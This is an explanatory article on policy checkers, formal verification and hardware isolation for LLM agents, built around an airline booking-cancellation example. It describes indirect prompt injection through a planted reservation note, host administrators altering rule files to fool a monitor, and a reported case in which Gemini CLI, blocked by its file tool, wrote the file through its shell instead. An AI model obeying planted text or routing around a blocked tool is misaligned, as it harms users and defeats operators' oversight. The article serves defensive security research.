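# Policy Checks and Hardware Isolation for LLM Agents: Why One Layer of Security Is Not Enough

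## How an agent acts, and two ways its actions can be corrupted

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs inside a software loop and acts through tools over several steps. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the loop runs the function and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and automate office work. The tools reach files, payment systems and databases, and some of the changes they make are hard or impossible to undo.

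Security researchers protect these actions in two main ways. Some put a policy checker between the model and its tools. This program runs outside the model and allows or blocks each proposed call according to written rules. Others protect the machine that runs the agent and the checker, so that its administrator cannot read or alter the running software. The first approach comes from formal verification and the second from hardware security, and they defend against different attackers. Even a bug-free checker makes the wrong decision if someone who controls the machine feeds it false information, and protecting the machine does not stop a malicious document from misleading the agent.

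### One cancellation, step by step

A common test case is the airline customer-service agent from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks with a simulated customer and changes records in a test database. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) works through the request "Cancel reservation RES123." The agent must confirm that the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours. The full policy is looser. *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists four conditions, any one of which is enough for a cancellation: booking within the last 24 hours, business class, travel insurance, or a cancellation by the airline itself. The 24-hour rule is enough to show how the process works.

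Suppose the booking is 26 hours old. The agent starts with read-only calls that look up the time of booking and compute the hours since then. The model should now decline, but suppose it misapplies the rule and proposes the cancellation anyway.

| Step | What happens | Software it relies on | Machine it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User text | The passenger asks to cancel RES123 | Chat page, agent loop | Passenger's device, airline's server |
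| Model | The model takes in the policy, the conversation and the lookup results, and outputs its next step | The model and the program that runs it | A server with graphics processors, often another company's |
| Proposed tool call | The loop turns the output into a function name and an argument: cancel, RES123 | Agent loop | Airline's server |
| Policy checker | The checker compares the call with the rules and the age of the booking | Checker, rule file, clock, lookup results | Usually the airline's server |
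| Tool | If the checker allows the call, the tool sends the request with the airline's credentials | Tool code, stored credentials | Airline's server or a separate tool server |
| External service | The reservation system changes the record and returns a result, which the loop adds to the model's input | Reservation system, database | The reservation system's own machine |

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) built a checker that works at the fourth row. It intercepts each call the agent proposes and either lets it run or blocks it and prompts the agent to revise its plan. With 26 hours elapsed and the 24-hour rule in force, the checker blocks the call to cancel RES123.

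No lower layer of the system would have stopped the mistake. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some of the benchmark's tools are deliberately permissive and will change records whenever their arguments have the right form, even if the policy forbids the change. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules. A real airline could build the 24-hour rule into its reservation system, so that the model's mistake would produce an error message instead of a lost booking. The benchmark resembles an organisation whose rules exist only in a document for staff.

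The airline's server in the table is often a virtual machine that the airline rents from a cloud company. The virtual machine runs on a host, which includes the physical machine, its operating system, its hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and whoever administers them. The loop, the checker and the rule file all depend on the host.

### Text that misleads the model, and a host that alters the check

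The mistaken cancellation did not require an attacker. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) sorts deliberate attackers into four classes by how much of the system they control. The weakest has no privileged access and can only craft what the agent reads. A much stronger one controls the hypervisor, the cloud management software and the configuration of the physical machine. The other two are a hostile customer on the same hardware and a compromised fellow agent. For a single airline agent, the attacker who crafts text and the attacker who controls the host illustrate the two problems most clearly.

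The text attacker uses prompt injection, placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker might write in the notes field of RES123 that the airline has cancelled the flight and that the agent must cancel the booking. When the agent looks up the reservation, the model receives this note along with the time of booking and proposes the cancellation. The attacker only needs to be able to write something that the agent will later read. Security researchers call this form indirect because the text arrives through a document or a tool result rather than from the user. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

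Such attacks work because agents process all their inputs together. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ring-0 by Default* that a single model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool results, file contents and everything else, and cannot separate one source from another. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the same flaw as an inverted order of trust. The developer's instructions should carry the most authority, followed by those of the operator, the user and the environment, yet most agents treat what the environment returns as authoritative. Chu traces every attack on tool use in a corpus of 116 papers to this flaw. One person did the classification, so "every" should be read with some caution, but the mechanism is not in dispute.

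How much a policy checker helps against the planted note depends on where it gets its facts. A checker that reads the booking time from the reservation record still computes 26 hours and blocks the call. In Winston and colleagues' design, a second language model extracts the facts from the conversation and the tool arguments, so a false statement in the conversation could reach the checker too. A checker also lets through any injected request that the rules allow. For example, if the note leads the agent to cancel a three-hour-old booking that its owner wants to keep, the 24-hour rule permits the call.

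A host attacker can corrupt an agent's actions without misleading the model. Suppose an employee of the cloud company, or an intruder with that employee's access, changes the limit in the rule file from 24 hours to 240. The checker compares 26 with 240 and allows the call, as its code requires. The attacker could also replace the checker with a program that approves everything, or change the booking time in memory just before the checker reads it. If the reservation system's reply travels unprotected, the attacker could rewrite it so that the agent tells a passenger that a booking is gone when it still exists. A host attacker can also read data without changing anything. Forough and colleagues point out that a cloud provider with hypervisor access obtains the user's conversation in plain text, whatever protections the application adds.

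### The reference monitor

The policy checker descends from an idea more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the central threat as a malicious user who has legitimate access and writes programs to get around the system's controls. An agent under prompt injection is in a similar position because it misuses tools it has legitimate access to.

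Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. In the airline case, the agent is the program and the cancellation tool is what it tries to use. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely.

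Engineers need mediation to ensure that the monitor is always invoked, which means every route to an effect has to pass through the check. Anderson added that if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. The study applied this to a Honeywell computer of the time. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. The whole operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

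Today's agents have the same gap. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents in containers and found that the checks were built into individual tools. The file tool of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, blocked writes outside the permitted folder, but in all five runs with a real model the agent wrote the file through its command shell, four times after the file tool had blocked it. An airline agent with a general tool for editing records could void RES123 in the same way if the checker covered only the cancellation tool. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) avoids the gap because it runs on the host, through which all of the agent's input and output passes, so it does not depend on which actions the agent declares.

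Isolation is meant to make a monitor tamper-proof. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, warned that altering the mechanism, whether by a program or by hand, destroys any guarantee. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor as tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process from the model, so the agent cannot modify its rules. This separation is a sound defense against the agent, but the operating system enforces it, and an administrator of the host can change the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent such tampering. The processor shields an area of memory from the host, and a signed statement from the hardware lets a remote party check which code runs there.

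Logical verification serves the remaining requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Anderson took this to mean capable of proof, and had a practical reason. Test teams had tried to break into standard commercial systems and into systems whose owners claimed to have modified them for security. Every attempt Anderson knew of had succeeded, but even a failed one would have shown only that the team had found no flaw. Developers of agent monitors can prove properties of the checker's own code, as in *Agenra* (2026), whose core consists of functions with machine-checked proofs in the language Lean. They can also turn each decision into a logic problem for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints over numbers, categories and other data can all be true together. Z3, the solver that Winston and colleagues use, can also return "unknown" when its procedure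 is incomplete or runs out of time, as *Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains, so a checker needs a rule for that case. By Anderson's reasoning, the solver becomes part of the mechanism, so it must also work correctly.

Many agents have no separate checker and rely on rules in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. Untrusted text in the same input may override a rule. The rule takes effect only when the model applies it, and nobody can analyse a large language model completely enough to show that it always will.

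### What a guarantee rests on

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. Anderson put it at the start of the design process, before any choice of mechanism, because different threats lead to different definitions of a secure system. The 1972 study also listed what the reference monitor assumes but does not provide: reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and working hardware. Those assumptions were reasonable for an air force that could guard its own computer rooms, but they fit badly when an airline rents its server from another company. A checker that meets all three requirements under the 1972 assumptions can still fail against a cloud administrator.

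Recent work on agents also differs on who counts as an attacker. Chu describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An attacker may be an outsider who plants content, a user with limited access, or a supplier of models or tools. None of these quite covers the administrator of the host, whom Forough and colleagues treat as the main adversary. Two papers can therefore both call an agent secure but cover different attackers.

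The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. One such claim is that the airline agent never cancels a booking more than 24 hours old. If a checker reads the booking time from the reservation record, the model is not in the trusted computing base, because the claim holds even if the model is mistaken or under an attacker's influence. This is the main attraction of a checker outside the model. The trusted computing base does include the checker, the rule file, the solver, the clock, the reservation lookup and the loop that sends each call to the checker. It also includes the operating system and the hypervisor beneath them, and everyone with the right to change any of these components. In Winston and colleagues' design, it includes the second language model too, because a wrong value from that model can produce a wrong verdict.

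Proofs reduce how much has to be trusted, but by less than one might expect. Even with a proved core, *Agenra* depends on the compiler, the protection of the path between agent and tools, and the accuracy of its information sources. If someone compromises a directory that supplies addresses, the monitor follows its rule correctly and approves the wrong address. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that the policy's author left out.

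In one of the strongest published results, He et al. report no policy violations in 207 tasks with four models. That result covers agents that stray from their instructions on a machine nobody has tampered with. An attacker who controls the host could move the booking time of RES123 forward by a day. The monitor would then receive a false but well-formed fact and allow the cancellation without registering a violation. Running the monitor in a TEE could remove the host's operating system and hypervisor from the trusted computing base. The trusted computing base would instead include the processor, its attestation mechanism and whoever checks the signed statement. It would still include the reservation system, which would run on a separate machine.

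## How a solver checks a tool call against a written policy

Comparing 26 hours with a 24-hour limit takes one line of ordinary code. A whole policy is harder to check because its rules interact. For example, the airline accepts any of four grounds for a cancellation, but none of them applies if the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Winston and colleagues built their checker around the SMT solver Z3, which evaluates all the rules and the facts of a case together. One of their failure cases shows that the checker's result can depend heavily on the exact form of the formulas.

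### From a written rule to a solver query

Before the agent runs, a language model, guided by a person, translates the written policy into formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. The formulas refer to the arguments of tool calls and to whatever else the agent can observe. Each tool has a schema that lists the variables its rules use. For the cancellation tool, the schema might contain a whole number for the hours since booking, a category for the cabin class and a true-or-false value for travel insurance.

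When the agent proposes a call, a second language model fills in the schema from the conversation. For RES123, it might record 26 hours since booking and no insurance. The checker then gives Z3 the policy formulas, these values and the proposed call. Z3 searches for values for the variables that make every formula true. If such values exist, the query is satisfiable and the checker lets the call run. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the checker blocks the call.

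For an unsatisfiable query, Z3 can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be true together. For RES123, the core would contain the 24-hour rule, the value 26 and the proposed cancellation, but it could leave out the baggage rules. The checker sends the core back to the agent to show which rule blocked the call, and the agent gets up to three new attempts.

Blocking a forbidden tool call and explaining the violation to the agent both matter. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared several responses to forbidden actions by an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and was under attack. When the system ended the whole task, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks. When it blocked only the offending call and gave no reason, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. Explaining the violation without blocking the call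 raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When the system did both, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks and no attack succeeded.

### Why a booking that is 30 hours old can pass

In the failure case, the translated policy contained only half of the 24-hour rule. It had a formula under which a booking less than 24 hours old may be cancelled, and no formula for older bookings. Suppose a passenger asks to cancel a booking that is 30 hours old and that no other ground applies. A simplified query looks like this:

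```
(assert (=> (< hours 24) may_cancel))   ; the rule
(assert (= hours 30))                   ; the fact
(assert may_cancel)                     ; the proposed call
(check-sat)                             ; result: sat
```

The symbol `=>` means "if ... then". An if-then formula is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Here the condition, 30 < 24, is false, so the formula is true whatever value `may_cancel` has. Z3 can set `may_cancel` to true without contradicting anything, so the checker allows the call, as it would at 300 hours.

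A member of staff who reads "bookings under 24 hours old may be cancelled" assumes that older bookings may not. The solver makes no such assumption, so the translator has to write out the other half of the rule, that a cancellation is allowed *only if* the booking is under 24 hours old:

```
(assert (=> may_cancel (< hours 24)))
```

If `may_cancel` is true, `hours` must now be less than 24, but the query fixes it at 30. No assignment satisfies both, so the query is unsatisfiable and the checker blocks the call.

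The full policy, with its four grounds for cancellation, needs more care. A separate "only if" formula for each ground would demand all four at once. The passenger would need a booking less than 24 hours old, in business class, with insurance, on a flight that the airline had cancelled. The correct formula puts the alternatives in a single list:

```
(assert (=> may_cancel
    (or (< hours 24) business insured airline_cancelled)))
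```

If the translator omits `insured`, the checker will reject passengers who qualify through their insurance. Omitting any ground from the list makes the check too strict in this way. The check becomes too loose if the translator omits the whole formula.

### Consistent with the policy, or required by it

The query above tests whether permission to cancel is *consistent* with the policy, meaning that the rules, the facts and the permission can all be true together. To test whether the policy *requires* the permission, the checker instead asserts that the passenger may not cancel and uses Z3 to search for a satisfying assignment. If none exists, the permission follows from the rules and the facts.

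The two tests can give different answers for the same booking:

| Formulas for the 24-hour rule | Age of booking | Permission consistent with the policy? | Permission required by the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" alone | 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| "If" alone | 30 hours | Yes | No |
| "Only if" alone | 3 hours | Yes | No |
| "Only if" alone | 30 hours | No | No |
| Both | 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 30 hours | No | No |
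| Both | Unknown | Yes | No |

A good checker allows the cancellation at 3 hours and blocks it at 30. The "if" formula alone gives the right decisions under the second test and the wrong one under the first. The failure therefore came from using a formula suited to the second test with a checker that applied the first.

This mismatch is easy to introduce. In two of their four designs for translating the policy, Winston and colleagues used Automated Reasoning checks, a tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that is mainly meant to check factual claims in a chatbot's answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends the one-way if-then form as the most important pattern for writing rules. But the tool reports the two tests separately. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, it returns VALID when the rules prove a claim and SATISFIABLE when the claim could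 be true or false depending on further conditions. Under the one-way rule, it would return SATISFIABLE for a claim that the 30-hour booking qualifies. AWS advises developers to respond to that result by adding the missing information, asking the user or attaching a caveat, whereas a checker that allows every satisfiable call treats it as permission.

In the table's last row, the second language model fails to find the booking time. Z3 can assign any value to a variable that the query leaves open, so it can use 5 hours and report that the permission is consistent with the policy. The stricter test blocks the call because the permission does not follow from the information given to the checker.

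The stricter test fails when two rules contradict each other on the facts of a case, because every conclusion then follows from them, including permission for any call. The consistency test would block every call in that situation. A checker that uses the stricter test must therefore first confirm that the rules and the facts are compatible. AWS's tool returns a separate result, IMPOSSIBLE, for this case.

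Checkers without a solver also have to either allow or block a call when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into two types of simple rules. A prohibition blocks a call when a condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until a condition holds. If the relevant fact is missing, a prohibition allows the call and a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore favors preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

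### What the airline test measured

Winston and colleagues tested their checker on the airline tasks of TauBench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The test had 50 tasks, 13 tools and a policy of 1,242 words, and the agent attempted each task four times. The one-way 24-hour rule, which omitted the "only if" half, appeared in the third of the four translation designs, the first of the two that used AWS's tool.

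About half of the agent's write calls (calls that change records) were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it. With the checker, the agent also made fewer correct calls, but overall task accuracy held up and results were more consistent across the four attempts.

An invalid rate of 29% is high for a system in which a solver checks the calls. If Z3 worked correctly, an invalid call could pass only if the formulas were too weak, the extracted values were wrong or missing, or the call was a mistake that no policy rule covers, such as booking a permitted flight that the passenger did not ask for. The test supports the claim that the checker reduces violations in practice, but it does not support relying on the checker as a guarantee.

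Yu and colleagues reached a much lower violation rate on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. With their checker, 2.6% of the write calls that ran violated the policy, compared with 66.3% without it. They used a different model and a different definition of a violation, so the two studies are not evidence that simple rules work better than a solver. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the rate without the checker falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if the definition lets one "yes" cover several announced changes.

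The agent in this study also completed far fewer write calls, 116 with the checker and 353 without it, because the checker refused 226 attempts. It still solved more tasks on a single attempt, 47.6% compared with 39.2%, though that difference could be due to chance. The estimated share of tasks it would solve on four attempts in a row rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, which was statistically significant. Yu and colleagues explain that a forbidden change corrupts the booking database and makes the task fail, whereas a blocked call gives the agent a chance to find another plan. This may also explain the better consistency that Winston and colleagues observed.

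With the checker, violations on retail tasks fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of write calls, but task success did not improve. The benchmark had counted some runs that broke the rules as successful. Without the checker, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it.

### Errors the solver prevents and errors it inherits

A solver prevents mistakes in applying a rule to known facts, which language models still make even in simple cases. When Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of 160 write calls, it ruled in four cases that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour window. It disagreed with their rule-based checker on 77 calls, and in 30 of these the transcript showed that the model had the facts wrong. Z3 compares such numbers correctly, and a persuasive message from a customer cannot change how it applies a formula.

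Z3 enforces each rule exactly as written, so it does not catch errors in translating the policy. The 24-hour rule contains one such error. A language model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline policy, many of them duplicates. Yu and colleagues found that 29 had structural defects that would have kept them from working properly, as did 7 of the 53 rules for the retail policy. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two lookup tools the agent needed to log the customer in, so no conversation could have got past login. A telecom rule reversed the meaning of its source. The policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue.

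Extraction errors have the same effect even when every formula is correct. In AWS's example, an employee says "I've worked here for 2 years". If the variable counts months but its description does not mention the unit, the language model may record 2 instead of 24. In the airline case, a model that recorded a two-day-old booking as 2 hours old would get the cancellation approved. AWS's tool has several language models translate the same text and scores their agreement. This catches many errors, but the models can agree on a wrong reading.

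Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. They tested this on banking tasks by planting text claiming that the account holder had approved a transfer. No money reached the attacker, but in 4.9% of cases the agent sent a payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy permits. The design still depends on accurate tool results and an honest user.

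A rule can also be missing. AWS describes a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the tool may judge the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it could not translate, and AWS recommends treating untranslated text as a warning. In the retail test, 40 violations remained under Yu and colleagues' checker, and 21 of them fell under two clauses for which their compiler had produced no rule, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself.

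Checking calls one at a time also misses rules about the order of calls, which need formulas over whole sequences. Even a correct set of formulas gives no protection if someone who controls the host replaces it.

### Checking the encodings themselves

Several research groups have tried to catch translation errors before the checker goes into use. VeriGuard does this with program verification. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then runs automatically generated tests and passes the function and contract to the program verifier Nagini, which tries to prove that the function meets the contract. If the proof fails, the model revises its work. At run time, a language model still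 extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data.

The proof shows that the code satisfies the contract, but the same kind of model wrote both. Suppose the contract requires the function to return "allow" for bookings less than 24 hours old and sets no condition for older ones. A function that always returns "allow" satisfies this contract, so the proof succeeds and the 30-hour booking passes again. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that sound verification depends on a user confirming that the constraints match the intent. *interwhen* (2026) has the same dependence. It uses a language model to write a small verifier for each policy rule and a Lean proof that the verifier matches a specification, but a model also generates the specification.

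VeriGuard's test results are strong, but they show little about the value of the proofs. With each of four models, it stopped every attack in a benchmark that covers direct and indirect prompt injection and two other kinds of attack. A simpler defense, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack but left the agent less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 40.2% of tasks under the simpler defense and 63.3% under VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the generated policy alone cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. The rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark could not measure any further protection from the proofs.

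A second encoding can expose errors that a proof against a single specification would miss. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to build tests for agents rather than to check live calls. A language model reads a manual and writes a list of checks that a correct run must pass. It separately writes a model of the procedure, which specifies when each tool may run and what it changes. Z3 then searches for a sequence of calls that passes the checks but breaks the procedure. Another search looks for checks that reject runs the procedure allows.

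One of their examples comes from a manual for buying office hardware. The checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but didn't set an order for the two steps. Z3 found a sequence that assigned the worker first, which the procedure did not allow, and the system added the missing rule. The method could expose the 24-hour gap the same way if one encoding contained the "only if" half and the other did not. Z3 would return a cancellation at 30 hours as a case where the two encodings disagree.

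If both encodings left out the same half, Z3 would find no disagreement, which is a concern because GPT-5.4 wrote both. Anand and colleagues inspected every test case that passed automatic validation and found none in which the two encodings contained the same invented content. Agreement was also hard to reach, with 285 of 703 generated test cases making it into the final benchmark, including 57 of 80 for the airline. The search covers sequences of at most 16 calls, so it can miss conflicts that appear only in longer ones.

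*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) focuses on whether a formula errs toward being too strict or too weak. An enforced formula can be stricter than the policy's intent without letting a violation through, but it must not be weaker. In the paper's method, a language model proposes several formulas for the same sentence, and a solver orders them from strict to permissive. A language model then takes one step at a time and judges whether the extra cases that the next formula would allow still satisfy the original sentence. For the 24-hour rule, at the step from "under 24 hours" to "any age", the model would only have to judge whether bookings 24 or more hours old qualify. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through, since a wrong no just leaves the formula stricter than necessary.

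In 20 cloud security cases that experts judged, this method always chose a safe formula, while choosing the formula that most candidates agreed on was unsafe in 25% of cases. The improvement came from the ordering. When Acar and Goldweber had the same model judge each formula as a whole, the choice was unsafe in 25% of cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another 30%. The guarantee still depends on the model's yes answers being correct. In a further 152 statements, manual inspection of suspicious results confirmed three unsafe choices, and the uninspected results may include more.

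Developers can also test an encoding against examples. A single test with a 30-hour booking would expose the one-way rule, if someone thought to write it. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compiles policy documents into guard code for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, the system rewrites each guard until it passes tests based on examples that a language model generated. In June 2026, after the Winston study, AWS added workflows for improving policies with less manual effort, including one for customers who have written their own tests in plain language, according to its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

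Yu and colleagues instead replay their rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a checker completed its task. A rule that would have blocked many of the tool calls in those conversations is probably wrong. The replay caught the reversed telecom rule, which would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This method works less well for rare situations. In the airline and retail tests, one combination of rule and tool never came up in a successful conversation, so the replay provided no evidence about it.

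## Rules over sequences and data flows, and what their proofs assume

A checker that examines each call on its own can approve every step of a leak. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads records and another that sends email, and a user asks it to email the public parts of a private report to a colleague. The task needs both tools, so the policy has to permit both calls. If a planted instruction then makes the agent paste the whole report into the email, the checker still approves both calls, and the private parts are disclosed.

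A rule about the second call alone cannot reliably prevent this leak. The checker receives the body of the email as a string, and nothing in the string shows that it came from a private report, so the decision to allow the call has to depend on what happened earlier. Forbidding either tool would stop the leak, but it would also stop the task.

In the example, which comes from *Agenra*, the policy requires the body to come from a function that selects the public fields and the address to come from one designated directory lookup. It allows at most one attempt to send.

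| Proposed email | Decision | Record that the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public fields, to Alice | Allow | All of those below |
| Whole report, to Alice | Block | The text derives from a confidential record |
| Public fields, to another address | Block | The address that the directory returned |
| Unrelated public text, to Alice | Block | The function that produced the text |
| Public fields, to Alice, after a failed first attempt | Block | The one permitted attempt is used up |

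Other policies depend on the sequence of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail test case in which a customer gives an order number and asks to return a camera. The policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before looking up the order, but an agent guarded by a second language model looked it up immediately and disclosed its details. Looking up an order is a normal call, and it violated the policy only because the agent had not confirmed the customer's identity first.

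Developers can handle such cases by making the agent write out a plan and checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Or they can record earlier calls and the origin of each piece of data, and consult that record at every call. Kamath and colleagues took the second approach. Their system adds the proposed call to the list of past calls and uses an SMT solver to test whether the longer list still satisfies the rules. It runs this check while the model is still generating the call, so it can steer the model toward a permitted one. On retail and airline tasks, compliance with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

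### Labels that follow the data

Tracking the origin of data is called information-flow control, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on it from 1976. Each piece of data carries a label. The confidentiality part limits who may see the data, and the integrity part records whether an untrusted source could have shaped it. When a program combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels. In *Agenra*, a label consists of a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* such as "credentials", and a true-or-false value *t* for trust:

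(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

When two inputs are combined, the result has the higher of their two sensitivity levels and all the categories of both. It counts as trusted only if both inputs were trusted. Adding a public sentence to the private report therefore leaves the text confidential, and the rule for outgoing email blocks it.

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposed enforcing hard rules on an agent's actions instead of trying to detect injections. CaMeL, Fides and Progent, all from 2025, became the usual points of comparison for this approach.

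CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the steps of a task from the untrusted data they handle, and attaches capabilities to values to restrict where those values can go. According to Yu and colleagues, it stopped all attacks for some models, but lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that uses labels to track untrusted data. A language model cannot keep its inputs apart, so every call it proposes after reading an untrusted email must also be labeled untrusted, and a strict policy would block most useful actions. To avoid this, Fides stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the task depends on the content, a second model without tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed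 format.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Fides stopped every attack with suitable policies. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including Fides, so hiding the data alone was not enough. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

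*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls permissions instead of data. A language model writes a list of permitted calls for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver checks whether a change adds any permissions. If it does, it needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. An injected email may trick the model into requesting the email tool, but it cannot add the tool to the list unnoticed. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of changes there needed approval.

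When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, 5.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 46.5% without a defense. Twelve of the 16 successes came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but did not name the recipient's account, so a permission list based on the request could not specify the right account. Yu and colleagues' own checker, NOMOS, permits payments only to accounts that the user named or has dealt with before. It stopped the attackers' transfers, but in one of the two tasks it also blocked the real payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

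The drop in task completion can be much larger elsewhere. On AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack, NOMOS cut attack success from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut task completion without any attack from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks involve opening a link or messaging a channel that the agent found by reading, which is also how the attacks work. On travel tasks, where users mostly name what they want, completion fell by only 5 points. Rules about origin suit an agent that acts on the user's words much better than one whose job is to act on what it reads.

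### Checking a plan before the first call

Soteria, by He and colleagues, checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. The agent writes the plan as a flowchart in which each step makes at most one tool call and each branch has a condition. For the request "Cancel reservation RES123", a plausible plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is 24 or less. This plan handles the 24-hour rule correctly but doesn't check whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, so Soteria's verifier rejects it and reports the missing check to the planner.

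The verifier works out what must be true at each step, whichever route led there. Let Σ(s) stand for everything known at step *s*. It combines the branch conditions already passed with the results that the tools guarantee. The verifier turns each requirement into a formula and passes it to Dafny, an automated program verifier:

- **Tool preconditions:** If the plan calls a tool under condition *g*, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the tool's precondition, for example that the reservation number is valid.
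- **Progress:** Σ(s) must imply that at least one branch condition holds, so that the plan cannot get stuck. "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. Each step must also be reachable.
- **Policy compliance:** On every path to an end state, the calls and their order must satisfy every policy rule.

A plan check can also require that one action follow another. One set of test tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A checker that sees one call at a time can block the write, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterward. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes that read.

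The agent can still depart from a verified plan, and some plans fail verification even after eight retries. Soteria therefore also monitors the agent as it runs, checking each call against the same rules. He and colleagues tested the whole system on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks with files and documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guards, using four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On retail tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%. Planning was expensive, at about $0.80 per airline task compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent.

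The proofs about plans did little to eliminate violations. When He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Violations reached zero only when they added the monitor. They counted violations against the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor produces a count of zero by design. The count can therefore miss violations of rules that the formulas omit or misstate. They had reviewed the formulas by hand, clause by clause, but still found some to correct and others to add when they audited the results.

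### Proofs about the checker itself

A checker that tracks history is more complicated than one that compares two numbers, so it is more likely to have a bug. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker written in the proof language Lean. Its rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring that a matching event has happened before or that a condition has held since some event. The main proof shows that the checker allows a call only if the call and the history satisfy an independent logical definition of the policy. The checker blocks the call if a fact is missing or malformed.

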